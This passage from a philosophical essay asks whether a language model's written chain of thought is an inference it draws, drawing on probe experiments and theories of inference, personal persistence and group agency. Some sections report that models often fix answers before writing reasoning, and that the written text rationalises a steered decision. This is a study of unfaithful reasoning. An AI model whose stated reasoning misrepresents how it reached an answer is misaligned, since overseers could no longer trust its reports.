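For Claude Opus 4.5, it seems to matter whether the filler can attend to the question. Filler raised the model's multiplication score by about nine points when it came after the question, but by less than two when it came before and so could not attend to it. A gain of three or four points, as in Qwen3-235B, is therefore weak evidence of hidden reasoning. Larger gains are better evidence, especially when researchers can also read and alter the intermediate values, as Brauer and colleagues did.

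### Answers that exist before the text reaches them

A chain may also add nothing because the model's answer is already fixed before the chain is written. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each chain, they estimated the model's final answer in three ways. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the network's internal vectors. They cut the chain short and forced the model to answer. They also asked another language model, which saw only the text so far, whether that text indicated an answer yet.

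On MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the answer was clear from the text. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe could read DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the model wrote a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

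On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three estimates instead started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in rate of improvement between the probe and the reader of the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

Even on MMLU, some chains changed the answer. One question was about what a print statement does in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer that is correct for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in it rose to 90%. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

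Stopping a chain once the probe is confident of the answer removes much of the text with little loss of accuracy. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. So even on questions where the chain matters, the model often keeps writing after it has its answer.

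Models can also decide early what to do. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that a simple probe can predict, before the visible reasoning starts, whether a reasoning model will call an external tool such as a search engine. When the researchers altered the model's internal vectors to encourage or discourage the call, the decision shifted and the written reasoning tended to support the new decision.

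A probe that finds an answer may, however, be reading the candidate the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a network must represent that candidate whether or not it will finally choose it. They trained separate probes for the next candidate and the final answer on puzzles with several candidates, and tested them just before a model named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, the next-candidate probe was right 97% of the time, while the final-answer probe was right only 22% of the time, against 19% by chance. The final answer was still unreadable sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in the conclusion, but one token before, the probe found it 86% of the time.

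This weakens some claims about early decisions but probably not the main result on MMLU. When Han and colleagues tested a reasoning model on MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. Boppana and colleagues also found the early answers without a probe, by forcing the model to respond. On Han and colleagues' puzzles, the probe found no sign of the answer before the chain began, but the model solved 98.7% of them after writing a chain. This does not prove that the chain was necessary, because a probe can miss information it wasn't built to find.

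### What a better score leaves open

In a second task from Pfau and colleagues, a small network had to undo a shift in the digits of a list and then count the pairs that add up to zero. It learned what the shift was only at the end of the list. The network scored 79% with no intermediate tokens, 95% when it wrote out the restored numbers, and 94% when it merely had the shifted numbers repeated with dots between them. About nine-tenths of the benefit therefore came without writing any intermediate result, although the first two scores alone would suggest that the network needed the restored numbers in writing.

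A better score with a chain therefore does not show that the chain contains the inference. To show that, the model should fail when it answers directly, filler of similar length should not raise its score as much as the chain does, and changing a written result should change the answer accordingly. The results on algebra problems in Lanham and colleagues' study nearly meet all three conditions. Without a chain, the model scored 28% on questions with five options, filler did not help, and mistakes added to the chain changed about half of its answers.

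That was a model from 2023, and researchers can no longer assume that filler is useless. The experiments with invented facts such as Hay's birthplace make it unlikely that the models were giving answers they already had. A comparison with filler would still help show that they needed the word "Hay" and not just more token positions.

For a long enough list of permutations, theory can replace that comparison. If the standard conjecture is true, no reasonable number of dots is enough, so a model of fixed depth that always gets the final row right must be passing intermediate results through the tokens it writes. This doesn't prove that the tokens mean what they appear to mean, because a model could in principle record each row in a private code.

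## What counts as an inference, and what in a language model could draw one

Whether a model infers that Yoko Ono was the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* depends partly on what an inference is. One thought can cause another without any inference. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes a depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" and then, as he routinely does, thinks about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first.

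In the *Imagine* case, the inference would go like this:

1. John Lennon performed *Imagine*.
2. John Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono.
3. So the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* was Yoko Ono.

The written-out answer, "The performer is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono", contains both premises but not the conclusion. The words "Yoko Ono" complete the second premise, and a reader who remembers the question takes them as the answer. The pass that produces "Yoko" does the second lookup, and "Ono" only finishes the name, so "the last pass" here means the one that produces "Yoko".

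### Taking premises to support a conclusion

Boghossian thinks the depressive makes no inference because he doesn't regard his fun as a reason to believe in the suffering. Boghossian therefore proposes the taking condition: "Inferring necessarily involves the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion", and the thinker must draw the conclusion because he takes them to support it. The condition applies to reasoning that a person does consciously, to find out what follows from other things they believe. It doesn't apply to automatic processing, such as whatever lets you see that one object is further away than another.

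The condition explains why a mathematician would be upset to learn that an argument only made its conclusion probable, while a scientist often wouldn't. The difference makes sense if they take their premises to support their conclusions in different ways. The condition also explains why hardly anyone could infer Fermat's Last Theorem straight from the axioms of arithmetic, although it follows from them. Without the proof, they can't see the axioms as supporting it. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, adds that we criticise people for hasty or biased inferences, whereas misreading the emotion on someone's face is more like a perceptual illusion.

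It is hard to say what taking is. Suppose it is a belief that if the two premises are true, so is the conclusion. If this belief is a third premise, the thinker must take all three to support the conclusion, which requires a fourth, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll described this regress in 1895. If the belief is not a premise, we need to know what distinguishes it from one. Presumably the thinker bases the conclusion on the premises and not on this belief, but basing a conclusion on premises is what we were trying to explain.

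Boghossian finds attractive the view that taking is following a rule, such as the rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", but this view leads to another regress. Suppose you have a rule to answer every email immediately. To follow it, and not merely happen to do what it requires, you have to know what it requires, recognise that an email has arrived, and conclude that you must answer now. Drawing that conclusion is an inference. If every inference involves following a rule, and following a rule always involves an inference, nobody can begin to infer anything.

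Boghossian considers two solutions and rejects both. If following a rule just means being disposed to act in line with it, then one thought merely causes another, as in the depressive. If unconscious machinery applies the rule, the person isn't doing the reasoning. He ends up treating rule-following as something basic that we cannot analyse, and he admits that this makes it hard to see what natural process an inference could be. So even with a complete account of a model's layers and cached state, researchers could not tell which part of the model, if any, was the taking.

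The last pass doesn't infer anything by this standard. Nothing suggests that it aims to find out what follows from its premises, and its lookup resembles the automatic processing that the account excludes. The chain comes a little closer to inferring, because it can include words that present the premises as support for the conclusion, as in "Lennon performed it and Ono was his wife, so the answer is Ono". But the actual *Imagine* chain links its facts only with "whose", which doesn't present either fact as a reason.

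Asking the model afterwards would not settle whether it had drawn an inference. It would probably mention Lennon, but so might a model that had gone straight from the song to the widow by association. Boghossian similarly argues that people's readiness to cite certain premises may be good evidence that those premises were their reasons, but can't be what made them their reasons.

Neither the last pass nor the *Imagine* chain meets the taking condition. A chain in which the model checks its own steps is a better candidate. Boghossian quotes Pettit, who holds that a reasoner must be able to ask whether propositions are consistent and let the answer guide its beliefs. The model that Bogdan and colleagues studied did something like this when it noted that two methods had given different answers and rechecked its arithmetic. But a self-checking chain could meet the condition only if there were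 a thinker behind it who did the asking. Millière and Buckner point out that if language models have no beliefs or other attitudes, they cannot reason by such a demanding standard.

### Basing one belief on another

Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the taking condition would rule out much of our knowledge. Suppose you hear that it will rain tomorrow, go to bed wondering whether your friend will cancel a bike ride, and wake up knowing that they will. You have inferred this from the forecast and what you know about your friend, without consciously considering whether these support your conclusion. A toddler who hears the front door and calls out "Dada!" presumably has no concept of support. If we deny that the toddler infers who is at the door, it is hard to explain how the toddler knows.

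You know that the bike ride is off only because you know about the forecast and your friend. If you had merely guessed at the forecast, you wouldn't know that the ride was off, so your knowledge of the ride depends on your knowledge of the forecast in more than a causal way. This counts against the view that conclusions like this one are intuitions with ordinary causes and not inferences.

Smithies also denies that the taking condition separates inference from association. Suppose the depressive does take his fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and that this sets off, by association, the belief that he is the King of Spain. He hasn't inferred that he is a king. If the same thoughts instead set off, again by association, the belief that the world is full of suffering, he hasn't inferred that either, even though he takes his premise to support it. The premises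 have to cause the conclusion in the right way, which the taking condition doesn't specify. Smithies doubts that anyone can specify it, but argues that this doesn't favor Boghossian's account, which relies on the same unexplained connection.

The remaining requirement is simpler. To infer something, a thinker must base one belief on others. Experiments can test part of this in a language model. If you change "John Lennon" to "Paul McCartney" in the unfinished chain, a model that relies on the name should continue with one of McCartney's wives. Lanham and colleagues saw this kind of dependence when they added mistakes to a model's written reasoning.

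The two beliefs also have to belong to the same thinker. In the *Imagine* chain, one pass selected Lennon and another used his name to find Ono. If something persists through both passes and holds both beliefs, it can meet this requirement, and the inference is spread over the chain. If nothing persists, the last pass could still meet it as long as it comes to believe that Lennon is the performer by processing those words, since people often infer things from premises that somebody else supplied.

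Consciousness may be a further obstacle. Smithies suggests that perhaps a state belongs to a person, and not just to a system inside the person, only if the person can become conscious of its content. The person need not be conscious of it during the inference. But if nothing in a language model is ever conscious, this restriction would exclude both the chain and the pass.

### Transitions that depend only on form

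Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, want an account that psychologists can use, so they begin with inferences that people make without noticing. In one experiment they cite, people saw a sentence of the form "if P then Q" for two and a half seconds. P then appeared for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice, and people processed Q faster as a result. When Q appeared briefly instead, they didn't process P any faster. Mere association between P and Q should have sped up processing in both directions, so people seem to have applied the valid rule automatically.

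They call the basic kind of inference a bare inferential transition. A move from state A to state B counts as one under three conditions:

- A and B have parts arranged in a structure, like the words of a sentence.
- The system is built so that, other things being equal, any state with A's structure leads to one with B's.
- No other factor is responsible for the move.

The system doesn't have to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress never starts. The system also doesn't have to take the premises to support the conclusion, although Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reserve the term "rich inferential transition" for cases where the thinker would be willing to think "P, therefore Q".

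Because only structure counts, even a system that always goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" isn't inferring unless it also uses the thought "if it is raining, the streets are wet". Likewise, someone who goes from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" infers this only by using the thought that whatever is red is coloured.

This counts against treating the last pass as an inference. The pass gets from Lennon to Ono because the weights store a fact about them, and no rule of logic leads from one name to the other. Retrieving that fact supplies a premise, which is different from drawing a conclusion. Even the loosest account that Millière and Buckner discuss, on which animals can infer by comparing things with remembered examples, would require a procedure that generalises, not just recall of a memorised pair.

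Once the model has written "whose spouse is Yoko Ono", both premises are explicit and the conclusion follows from their structure. If the performer is *b* and *b*'s spouse is *c*, then the performer's spouse is *c*. The *Imagine* chain ends before stating that conclusion. If the model went on to write "So the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is Yoko Ono", a single pass might make the formal step, because its input would contain both premises.

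Transformers can learn formal steps of this kind. Millière and Buckner describe a network trained on short programs in which finding a variable's value meant following a chain of assignments from one variable to another. At first the network relied on shortcuts tied to particular content, but eventually its attention heads moved information between positions according to the program's structure, whatever the variables and values were. Millière and Buckner leave open whether this is a bare inferential transition, because it is unclear whether the network's vectors have sentence-like parts and whether its method is as robust as a built-in rule should be.

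Models trained on ordinary text are less consistent. Millière and Buckner report that language models can develop a general mechanism for syllogisms, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the network can override it when a valid argument has a false conclusion. People make similar mistakes and are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable, so these lapses don't show that language models can't draw inferences.

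The *Imagine* chain also contains a formal step that extends over several passes. After writing the performer's name, the model writes "whose spouse is", which applies a relation from the question to the new name. In effect, it replaces "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" with "the spouse of John Lennon", and the same replacement works for any names and relations. Balesni and colleagues trained models that could do this in writing for invented couples, although the models had practised no two-hop questions about those couples and their direct answers were at chance. The models therefore showed an ability to apply a general rule only when they wrote out the steps.

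So the chain may meet the definition even though the last pass does not, provided that written words can be the states that the transition connects. Words have the right structure, which avoids the doubt about vectors. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are describing transitions between thoughts, and a shopping list isn't a thought just because it consists of words. Sampling is less of a problem, because they could treat the software's choice of an unlikely token as a performance error, which is their term for a failure caused by interference from another system or from a lower level, such as a blow to the head.

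### William James's twelve men

If an inference needs one thinker who holds both premises, combining several parts may not be enough to produce an inference. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James imagined telling twelve men one word each of a twelve-word sentence. Whether the men stand in a row or crowd together, and however hard each thinks of his word, James argued that "nowhere will there be a consciousness of the whole sentence."

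James was attacking the theory that complex experiences are made of many tiny ones. He held that a hundred feelings remain a hundred separate feelings, however closely you pack them. If a consciousness of the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling. The others might cause it, but they would not add up to it. So even if every part of a thought is present somewhere, anyone who concludes that there is a single thinker has to explain what unites the parts.

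James's twelve men don't communicate, so none of them has the whole sentence in mind. Suppose instead that each man whispers to the next his own word and all the words he has heard. The twelfth man then thinks the whole sentence, but we still have no reason to say that the row of men does. A language model also handles a sentence one piece at a time, and it resembles this second row because each position can draw on all the earlier ones.

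With an inference, it also matters who did the work. If someone tells a man Lennon's name and he then identifies Lennon's wife, he may know the answer, but he did only half the work of finding it. That is some reason to credit the pair with the inference, as with the two clerks in the letting agency.

James's argument is also about consciousness, which inference may not require. We can attribute a judgment to a court without supposing that the court feels anything, and the experiment with briefly shown premises suggests that people can infer without being aware of all their premises. So the argument matters most for Boghossian's account, on which thinkers must at least be able to become aware of why they move from premises to conclusion. James's argument doesn't rule out a chain of passes making a bare inferential transition.

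### What lasts from one pass to the next

Sloan takes the model to be a single forward pass, which is the most restrictive candidate for the thinker. On that view, none of the model's attitudes outlasts the pass, so the model cannot have an attitude held by the whole chain. Either the last pass makes the inference, with "John Lennon" as a premise it receives, or no inference occurs.

Jonathan Birch reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025). People who chat with a language model often feel that one companion is there throughout, which Birch calls the persisting interlocutor illusion. One step of the conversation might run in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, and he argues that only the text connects them. He compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment. Giving each doctor a full transcript of the earlier appointments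 doesn't make them the same doctor.

Birch allows that each step might reconstruct beliefs that fit the conversation so far. But he thinks the model's internal state at one step doesn't determine enough of its state at the next for the two to belong to one persisting individual. He doesn't rule out that something conscious happens within a single pass.

If he is right, nothing lasts long enough to hold a chain-level attitude. But his own comparison shows that an inference can occur without a persisting subject. If one doctor notes an allergy and the next reads the notes and works out that a certain drug would be dangerous, the second doctor has made the inference, and the notes have only supplied a premise. The last pass could infer in the same way, at least on an account as undemanding as Smithies's. The *Imagine* chain also leaves little undetermined from step to step, since nearly all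 the probability at the crucial point presumably falls on "John".

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) reply that attention connects successive passes much more richly than a transcript could. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of what these links carry also resembles a mental state. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan to end a line on "rabbit" does much of what an intention does, since it forms before the words it influences and brings about the ending it represents.

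They also ran a small experiment on the open model Qwen 3 32B. They gave it a conversation in which it had come to describe itself as conscious. When asked ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they altered only the cached state at the positions of its earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged, it called itself a language model all ten times. Later passes were therefore using the stored results of earlier passes as well as the text.

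The number of links indicates how much information could pass between positions, but not how much of that information resembles a belief. Birch could also reply that only the text still has to survive, because the same model can rebuild its cache from it. Beckmann and Butlin accept that rebuilding the cache is standard practice when a conversation moves to another server. They offer two interpretations of this practice, either that a new individual begins by reconstructing its predecessor's history or that a single individual continues while its internal states lapse and return.

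The candidate they defend is the virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. Changing the model ends the virtual instance, because the new model cannot use the old one's cache. If another model took over the couplet after "His hunger", it would have to form its own plan and might end the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit".

The *Imagine* chain would still work after the same change. Any competent model that receives "The performer is John Lennon, whose spouse is" can finish it correctly, because the result of the first hop is in the text. The plan depends on cached state, but this inference can get from one hop to the next without it, and so without the connections that unify a virtual instance. Those connections therefore give better support to a chain-level intention, such as the plan to end on "rabbit", than to a chain-level inference about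 Lennon's wife.

Beckmann and Butlin take two further views seriously, both based on personas, the stable characters that models adopt, such as the helpful assistant. The first is that a mind lasts as long as a conversation keeps the same persona. The second is that a single mind is present wherever a given model adopts that persona. On the second view, the belief about Ono would belong to something far larger than any chain, and this mind could believe one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another.

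### Threads and characters

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), looks for something that can last through a whole conversation even if the provider switches models partway. He settles on the thread, a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before. A thread can have quasi-beliefs, meaning that we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with those beliefs. Having quasi-beliefs does not settle whether it has real beliefs or is conscious.

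This is the easiest way to get a chain-level attitude. After the written answer, the thread behaves as if it believed that Ono was married to the performer of *Imagine*, so it quasi-believes this. But the thread would have behaved the same way if the model had written "Yoko Ono" straight away. A quasi-belief depends on how the thread behaves, so we can't tell from it whether the inference took one pass or several.

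It can also be unclear when a thread acquires a quasi-belief. After its training on Russ and Hay, GPT-4o could name the birthplace of Russ's spouse only if it wrote out the steps first. Whether the thread already quasi-believes, before writing anything, that the spouse was born in Showing depends on which answers we use to judge. It does if we use the answers it gives after writing out the steps. If we use its immediate answers, it doesn't, and writing "Hay" then helps to produce a new quasi-belief.

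In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) go further than Chalmers by arguing that a chatbot's character plausibly has real beliefs. They reply to Birch that his doctors differ in ways that two copies of a model do not. If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, with the same memories and dispositions, she would presumably continue the first doctor's mental life. Their more fundamental objection is that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, which is not where Birch looks for it. It can therefore continue when a different copy, or even a somewhat different model, produces the next reply.

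Like List and Pettit, they rely on Dennett's view, and their test is whether attributing beliefs to something predicts its behaviour more efficiently than describing its parts would. They contrast chatbots with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If two people on the island guessed what Wilson was thinking, nothing the ball did could show that either was wrong. But users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can find out by making it.

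Successful prediction isn't always enough reason to posit a mind, though. When Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen in Dungeons & Dragons, the other players can predict what the Queen will do from her desires. But they don't need to count the Queen as an extra mind, because Roberta's mind explains everything the Queen does and what happens when Roberta drops the role. Keeling and Street deny that a language model is related to its character as Roberta is to the Queen, because they think the model has no coherent psychology apart from the character.

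They don't try to prove Dennett's view, and by their own test the *Imagine* chain is a weak case for attributing beliefs. They concede that when a user tells a model "You are a pirate", a simple description of the model's function may predict its replies as well as attributing beliefs would. The same may be true of one short answer about a song. Beliefs could explain more in a long chain that includes doubts about a result and a switch to another method. But users often don't see such a chain, so it's unclear whether it belongs to a character that exists in the exchange between user and model.

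Keeling and Street also disagree with Beckmann and Butlin about what Birch is claiming. Beckmann and Butlin take him to deny that anything persists from one forward pass to the next. Keeling and Street think he probably allows persistence within a single running copy of a model, as long as every pass takes the same route through its sub-networks. Even neighbouring tokens will often fail to meet this condition because, as Beckmann and Butlin explain, each token takes its own route in models with such sub-networks, though all tokens share the attention layers.

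If something changes just after the model has written "John Lennon", these views differ on whether one subject makes both hops, as the table shows.

| View | Same copy continues | Same model on another server | Different model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan's forward pass | no | no | no |
| Birch, as Beckmann and Butlin read him | no | no | no |
| Birch, as Keeling and Street read him | yes, if the route stays the same | no | no |
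| Virtual instance | yes | on one of two readings | no |
| Chalmers's thread | yes | yes | yes |
| Character in the conversation | yes | yes | yes, if the models are similar enough |

Even where the answer is yes, the attitude would belong to a virtual instance, thread or character rather than to the chain itself. Each of these belongs to a conversation, which usually includes the user's question and may include many other exchanges. On these views, the chain is the process by which a longer-lasting thing forms a belief, much as a committee reaches its judgment through discussion.

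## Whether reasoning spread over tokens gives the chain attitudes of its own

It is a bolder claim that a chain of thought holds beliefs itself than that it helps something else to form them. Someone could argue for the bolder claim as follows:

1. Some models complete certain inferences when they write a chain of thought and fail to complete them when they answer directly.
2. In those cases, no single forward pass completes the inference.
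3. Whenever an inference reaches its conclusion, there is something that drew it and that holds the conclusion.
4. So the chain holds an attitude that no forward pass holds.

List and Pettit developed their theory for groups of people, and no philosopher cited here applies it to forward passes. The argument and the comparisons used to test it therefore extend the published work, and none of these philosophers has defended them.

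Premise 1 holds if inferring only means reaching an answer that depends on two or more stored facts. GPT-4o did that for Russ and Hay only in writing. It is less clear whether this should be called "inference". *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that the paper that popularised chains of thought explicitly left open whether the network was really reasoning, although its title includes the phrase "Elicits Reasoning". Hardly any chain would qualify as inference on Boghossian's account, so the argument is worth testing only on a less demanding one, such as Smithies's or Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's.

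### The judges and the passes side by side

To test premise 2, we can list what each pass contributes, as List and Pettit listed what each judge believes. The table compares the court, under its premise-based procedure, with the *Imagine* chain of a model that can't answer directly. For the court, the first and second premises are the valid contract and the breach, and the conclusion is liability. For the chain, they are Lennon's performance of the song and his marriage, and the conclusion is the answer to the question. A "yes" for a pass means only that the pass makes the corresponding words probable.

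| | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| The court | yes | yes | yes |
| Pass that produces "John" | yes | no view | no view |
| Pass that produces "Yoko" | reads it in the text | yes | yes, as its answer |
| The chain | yes | yes | yes, as its answer |

The acceptance condition requires a group to accept something that most or all of its members don't accept. The *Imagine* chain fails this condition, except in the trivial sense that the earlier passes hadn't reached the answer yet. The pass that produces "Yoko" has the question in its input and gives the answer itself. The court has to overrule two of its judges on liability, whereas none of the passes has a "no" in its row to be overruled.

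Most other chains will fail it too, because every token of an answer comes from the probabilities of the pass that wrote it. At least one pass has therefore normally given a high probability to whatever the chain states, so a chain can't easily do what the employee-owned company did when it adopted a sacrifice that all three employees opposed. A chain can reach an answer that conflicts with its earlier passes, as when DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to the question about Python. But the later passes gave the new answer a high probability, so this looks more like a person changing their mind than a court departing from its judges' opinions.

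Sampling allows a stranger exception. Suppose the pass after "The performer is" gives "John" a probability of 98% and "Paul" 1%, and the software randomly picks "Paul". Later passes may continue with "McCartney" and name one of his wives, so the text makes a claim that the earlier pass rated very unlikely. The chain would then depart from the pass's ranking because of a random number, which isn't a reason, whereas a premise-based court departs from its judges' opinions on liability because of their own findings.

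The table records only what each pass does with the text it receives. All the passes share the same weights, so their rows would be identical if the table recorded the knowledge stored in those weights. Unlike the rows for the three judges, which reflect different opinions, the rows for the passes differ because the passes have different inputs. The passes therefore look more like one person answering a series of questions than like a committee.

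### A list too long for one pass

The case for attributing attitudes to the whole chain is stronger when a model composes a list of permutations too long for one forward pass. Suppose a model is given a thousand instructions for rearranging a row of items. It writes the new row after each instruction, then writes "Answer:" and repeats the last row. Assume for simplicity that each row is one token. The pass that produces the answer only copies a row from the text, but if the list is long enough for that model, no single pass could have worked out that row from the instructions alone.

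The dependence condition requires that the chain's view of the final row not be a function of the passes' views of that row. Formally, the chain fails this condition because its answer is always whatever the last pass produces. Theorists of judgment aggregation would call this a dictatorship, where a group adopts one fixed member's judgment on every question. By the same reasoning, every court would be a dictatorship of the official who reads out the verdict, even though the official's statement follows from the court's judgment. Likewise, the last pass copies a row that an earlier pass worked out from the row before it, and so on back to the first instruction. In explanatory terms, the answer therefore depends on what many passes wrote about many different rows, which is set-wise dependence.

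However, the individual passes have no views for the chain's view to differ from. Judge 1 had an opinion on liability before the court reached its verdict, but the pass that wrote the tenth row had no opinion about the thousandth. Forcing the model to answer at once would produce an opinion, but it would be little better than a guess among 120 rows. And since every pass uses the same weights, it would be one model's guess, not the opinions of a thousand members.

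Sylvan's objection to List and Pettit is also easy to apply here. In *How to Be a Redundant Realist*, Sylvan argues that a group's belief may consist in attitudes of its members that are weaker than belief. Each later pass continues from the rows already in the text, and accepting a row requires less than working it out. If the chain's belief in the final row consists in the passes accepting rows in this way, it reduces to what the passes do.

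The long list best meets the inference condition. A thousand moves lead from the instructions to the final row, and no pass makes all of them. But this doesn't yet give the chain an attitude of its own, because the last pass accepts the same row as the chain, only on different grounds. The chain's acceptance rests on all the instructions, while the last pass's rests on a line of text. In the same way, someone who copies a total from a blackboard believes the same thing as the person who did the sum, but for a different reason. The autonomy thesis is about attitudes rather than their grounds, so the argument needs an attitude that no pass has, as when a court holds a defendant liable and most of its judges don't.

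### Checking, counting and stronger models

A network trained to check every step of a finished chain at once would seem to hold the entire argument in a single pass, much as judge 3 did. Similarly, a referee who works through a mathematician's proof can come to know the theorem by inference, even if she would never have found the proof. This is a good objection to the claim that no pass could ever hold the whole inference, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that no pass held it before the chain existed.

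When a new server takes over a conversation, it rebuilds the cache from the transcript, which is similar to checking. Beckmann and Butlin point out that if the original passes amounted to mental processes, and such processes consist of internal representations, the new server repeats them. But each step of this run starts from a row already in the text, so the network could get the last step right even if it got the first one wrong.

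The number of passes also depends partly on how we count them, since the written-out *Imagine* answer takes twenty passes on one count and eleven on another. We can keep premise 2 by restating it as the claim that no computation gets from the question to the conclusion without a sampled token in between. The comparison with a group is harder to keep, because an aggregation function needs a definite list of members, such as the three judges a court has however we describe it.

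A later, stronger model may be able to answer a question directly when an earlier one needed written steps, yet both may write the same chain. If only the earlier model's chain had an attitude of its own, nobody could tell by reading it. That is odd but not absurd, since two pupils can hand in the same working when only one of them needed to write it down.

Premise 2 concerns what the passes did on that occasion, not what they could have done. A model that could answer directly may still reach its answer through its chain. A proof that no pass could have made the inference is useful because it implies that none did.

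### Dividing a judgment among specialists

*Group knowledge and group rationality* (List 2005) is about how a group's structure affects what it can learn, and one of its examples is closer to a chain than the court is. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US intelligence services failed to draw certain inferences from the information they had, and many people blamed this on how the services were organised. A model that has stored two facts but can't combine them has a similar problem.

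List imagines an expert committee that must decide whether a city's residents face a higher risk of respiratory disease. In what List calls a distributed premise-based procedure, some members judge only whether particle pollution exceeds a certain level, and the others judge only whether that level would raise the risk. Each subgroup takes a majority vote, and the committee derives its conclusion from the two results. Nobody votes on the conclusion, so the committee's view of it can't be a function of members' votes on it.

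Dividing the work can also make the committee more accurate. Suppose fifty members judge two premises, and each member is right about each premise 60% of the time. Splitting into two subgroups, one for each premise, leaves fewer votes on each, but the committee still becomes more accurate if specialising makes each member right more than about 64% of the time.

The specialists know different things and can vote in any order, whereas forward passes share the same stored knowledge and must run in sequence, because each needs an earlier result. In that respect, the two clerks at the letting agency are more like a chain than the specialists are. But List adds a requirement that is easy to overlook in the clerks' case. A group can form a judgment only if its structure, formal or informal, lets it endorse the judgment as its own. A court can do this by announcing its verdict, but the people who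 happen to be in London's Leicester Square at one moment cannot endorse anything together.

A chain needs something similar, because not every sentence in it is a judgment. When the model that Bogdan and colleagues studied worked out how many bits a base-16 number has, it first wrote 20 and later 19. If a chain believed everything it contained, this one would believe both. Reasoning models usually separate their reasoning from the final answer, so a rough rule is that the model endorses what it says in the answer. But by that rule, the endorsement comes after the chain has ended.

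### Why an assembly line is not a believer

An assembly line produces a car that no single worker built. We can say that the factory built it, but that doesn't show that the factory believes anything. Premise 3 makes a similar mistake if it infers "one thing completed the inference and believes the result" from "the passes completed the inference between them". A defender could reply that a conclusion, unlike a car, has to belong to someone. But then the defender must show that there is a believer before calling the output a conclusion, so the output can't serve as the proof.

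List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes acting together from being an agent. When workers strike or villagers cooperate to provide something they all need, they bring about a result together, but the agents are still the individuals. For List, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. For example, someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen and wants some can go and get it.

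List thinks AI systems can meet these conditions, and even suggests that group agents are AI systems that run on social instead of electronic hardware. But List means whole systems, such as driverless cars, not the steps inside them. A chain that composes permutations has at most the first kind of state, since its rows represent arrangements of letters and later steps use them. It is hard to find anything the chain wants, and it can act only by adding to its own text. A system that can search the web or run programs may meet all three conditions, but then the agent is the whole system rather than the chain.

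List's main argument for the reality of group agents suggests a further test. If we can't explain how a firm behaves without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think that it is one. We can explain every row in the permutation chain as a lookup based on the previous row and the current instruction, so attributing a belief about the final row to the chain adds nothing. A chain that revises its plans may be harder to explain without attributing beliefs and aims to it. But even if we successfully interpreted such a chain as an agent, List, unlike Dennett, would count this only as evidence that it has the three features.

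List also concedes that no impossibility theorem shows that the attitudes of AI systems cannot be reduced to those of humans, but sees no need for one. In a group, the members' attitudes determine the group's attitudes, so it is tempting to reduce one to the other, and the theorem helps people resist doing so. A programmer's attitudes, by contrast, only help to cause what an AI system does.

This reply works for programmers but not for passes, which make up a chain much as members make up a group. Anyone who thinks that a chain has attitudes of its own therefore needs something like the theorem. The complexity result about permutations is the obvious candidate, but it concerns a different obstacle. The court has difficulty because its judges disagree, though each can work out a verdict. The passes have no disagreement to settle, but no single pass can get from the instructions to the final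 row.

### One reasoner with pen and paper

The same facts have a simpler reading. Suppose a woman divides 8,346 by 26 on paper. She finds that 26 goes into 83 three times with 5 left over, writes 3, brings down the 4, and continues this way until she reaches 321. She never had the whole calculation in mind at one moment, and perhaps she couldn't have done it in her head. Nobody concludes that the series of moments believes something that she doesn't. She did the division a little at a time and used the paper to keep track.

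On this reading, a single reasoner lasts through all the passes, and the chain is the reasoner's written work. Premise 3 is then true, because something did draw the inference, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the reasoner drew it, not the chain. The reading also fits the differences between passes and judges. The passes draw on one store of knowledge, have no independent opinions to reconcile, and can each build on an earlier result, as the woman does with the 5 left over.

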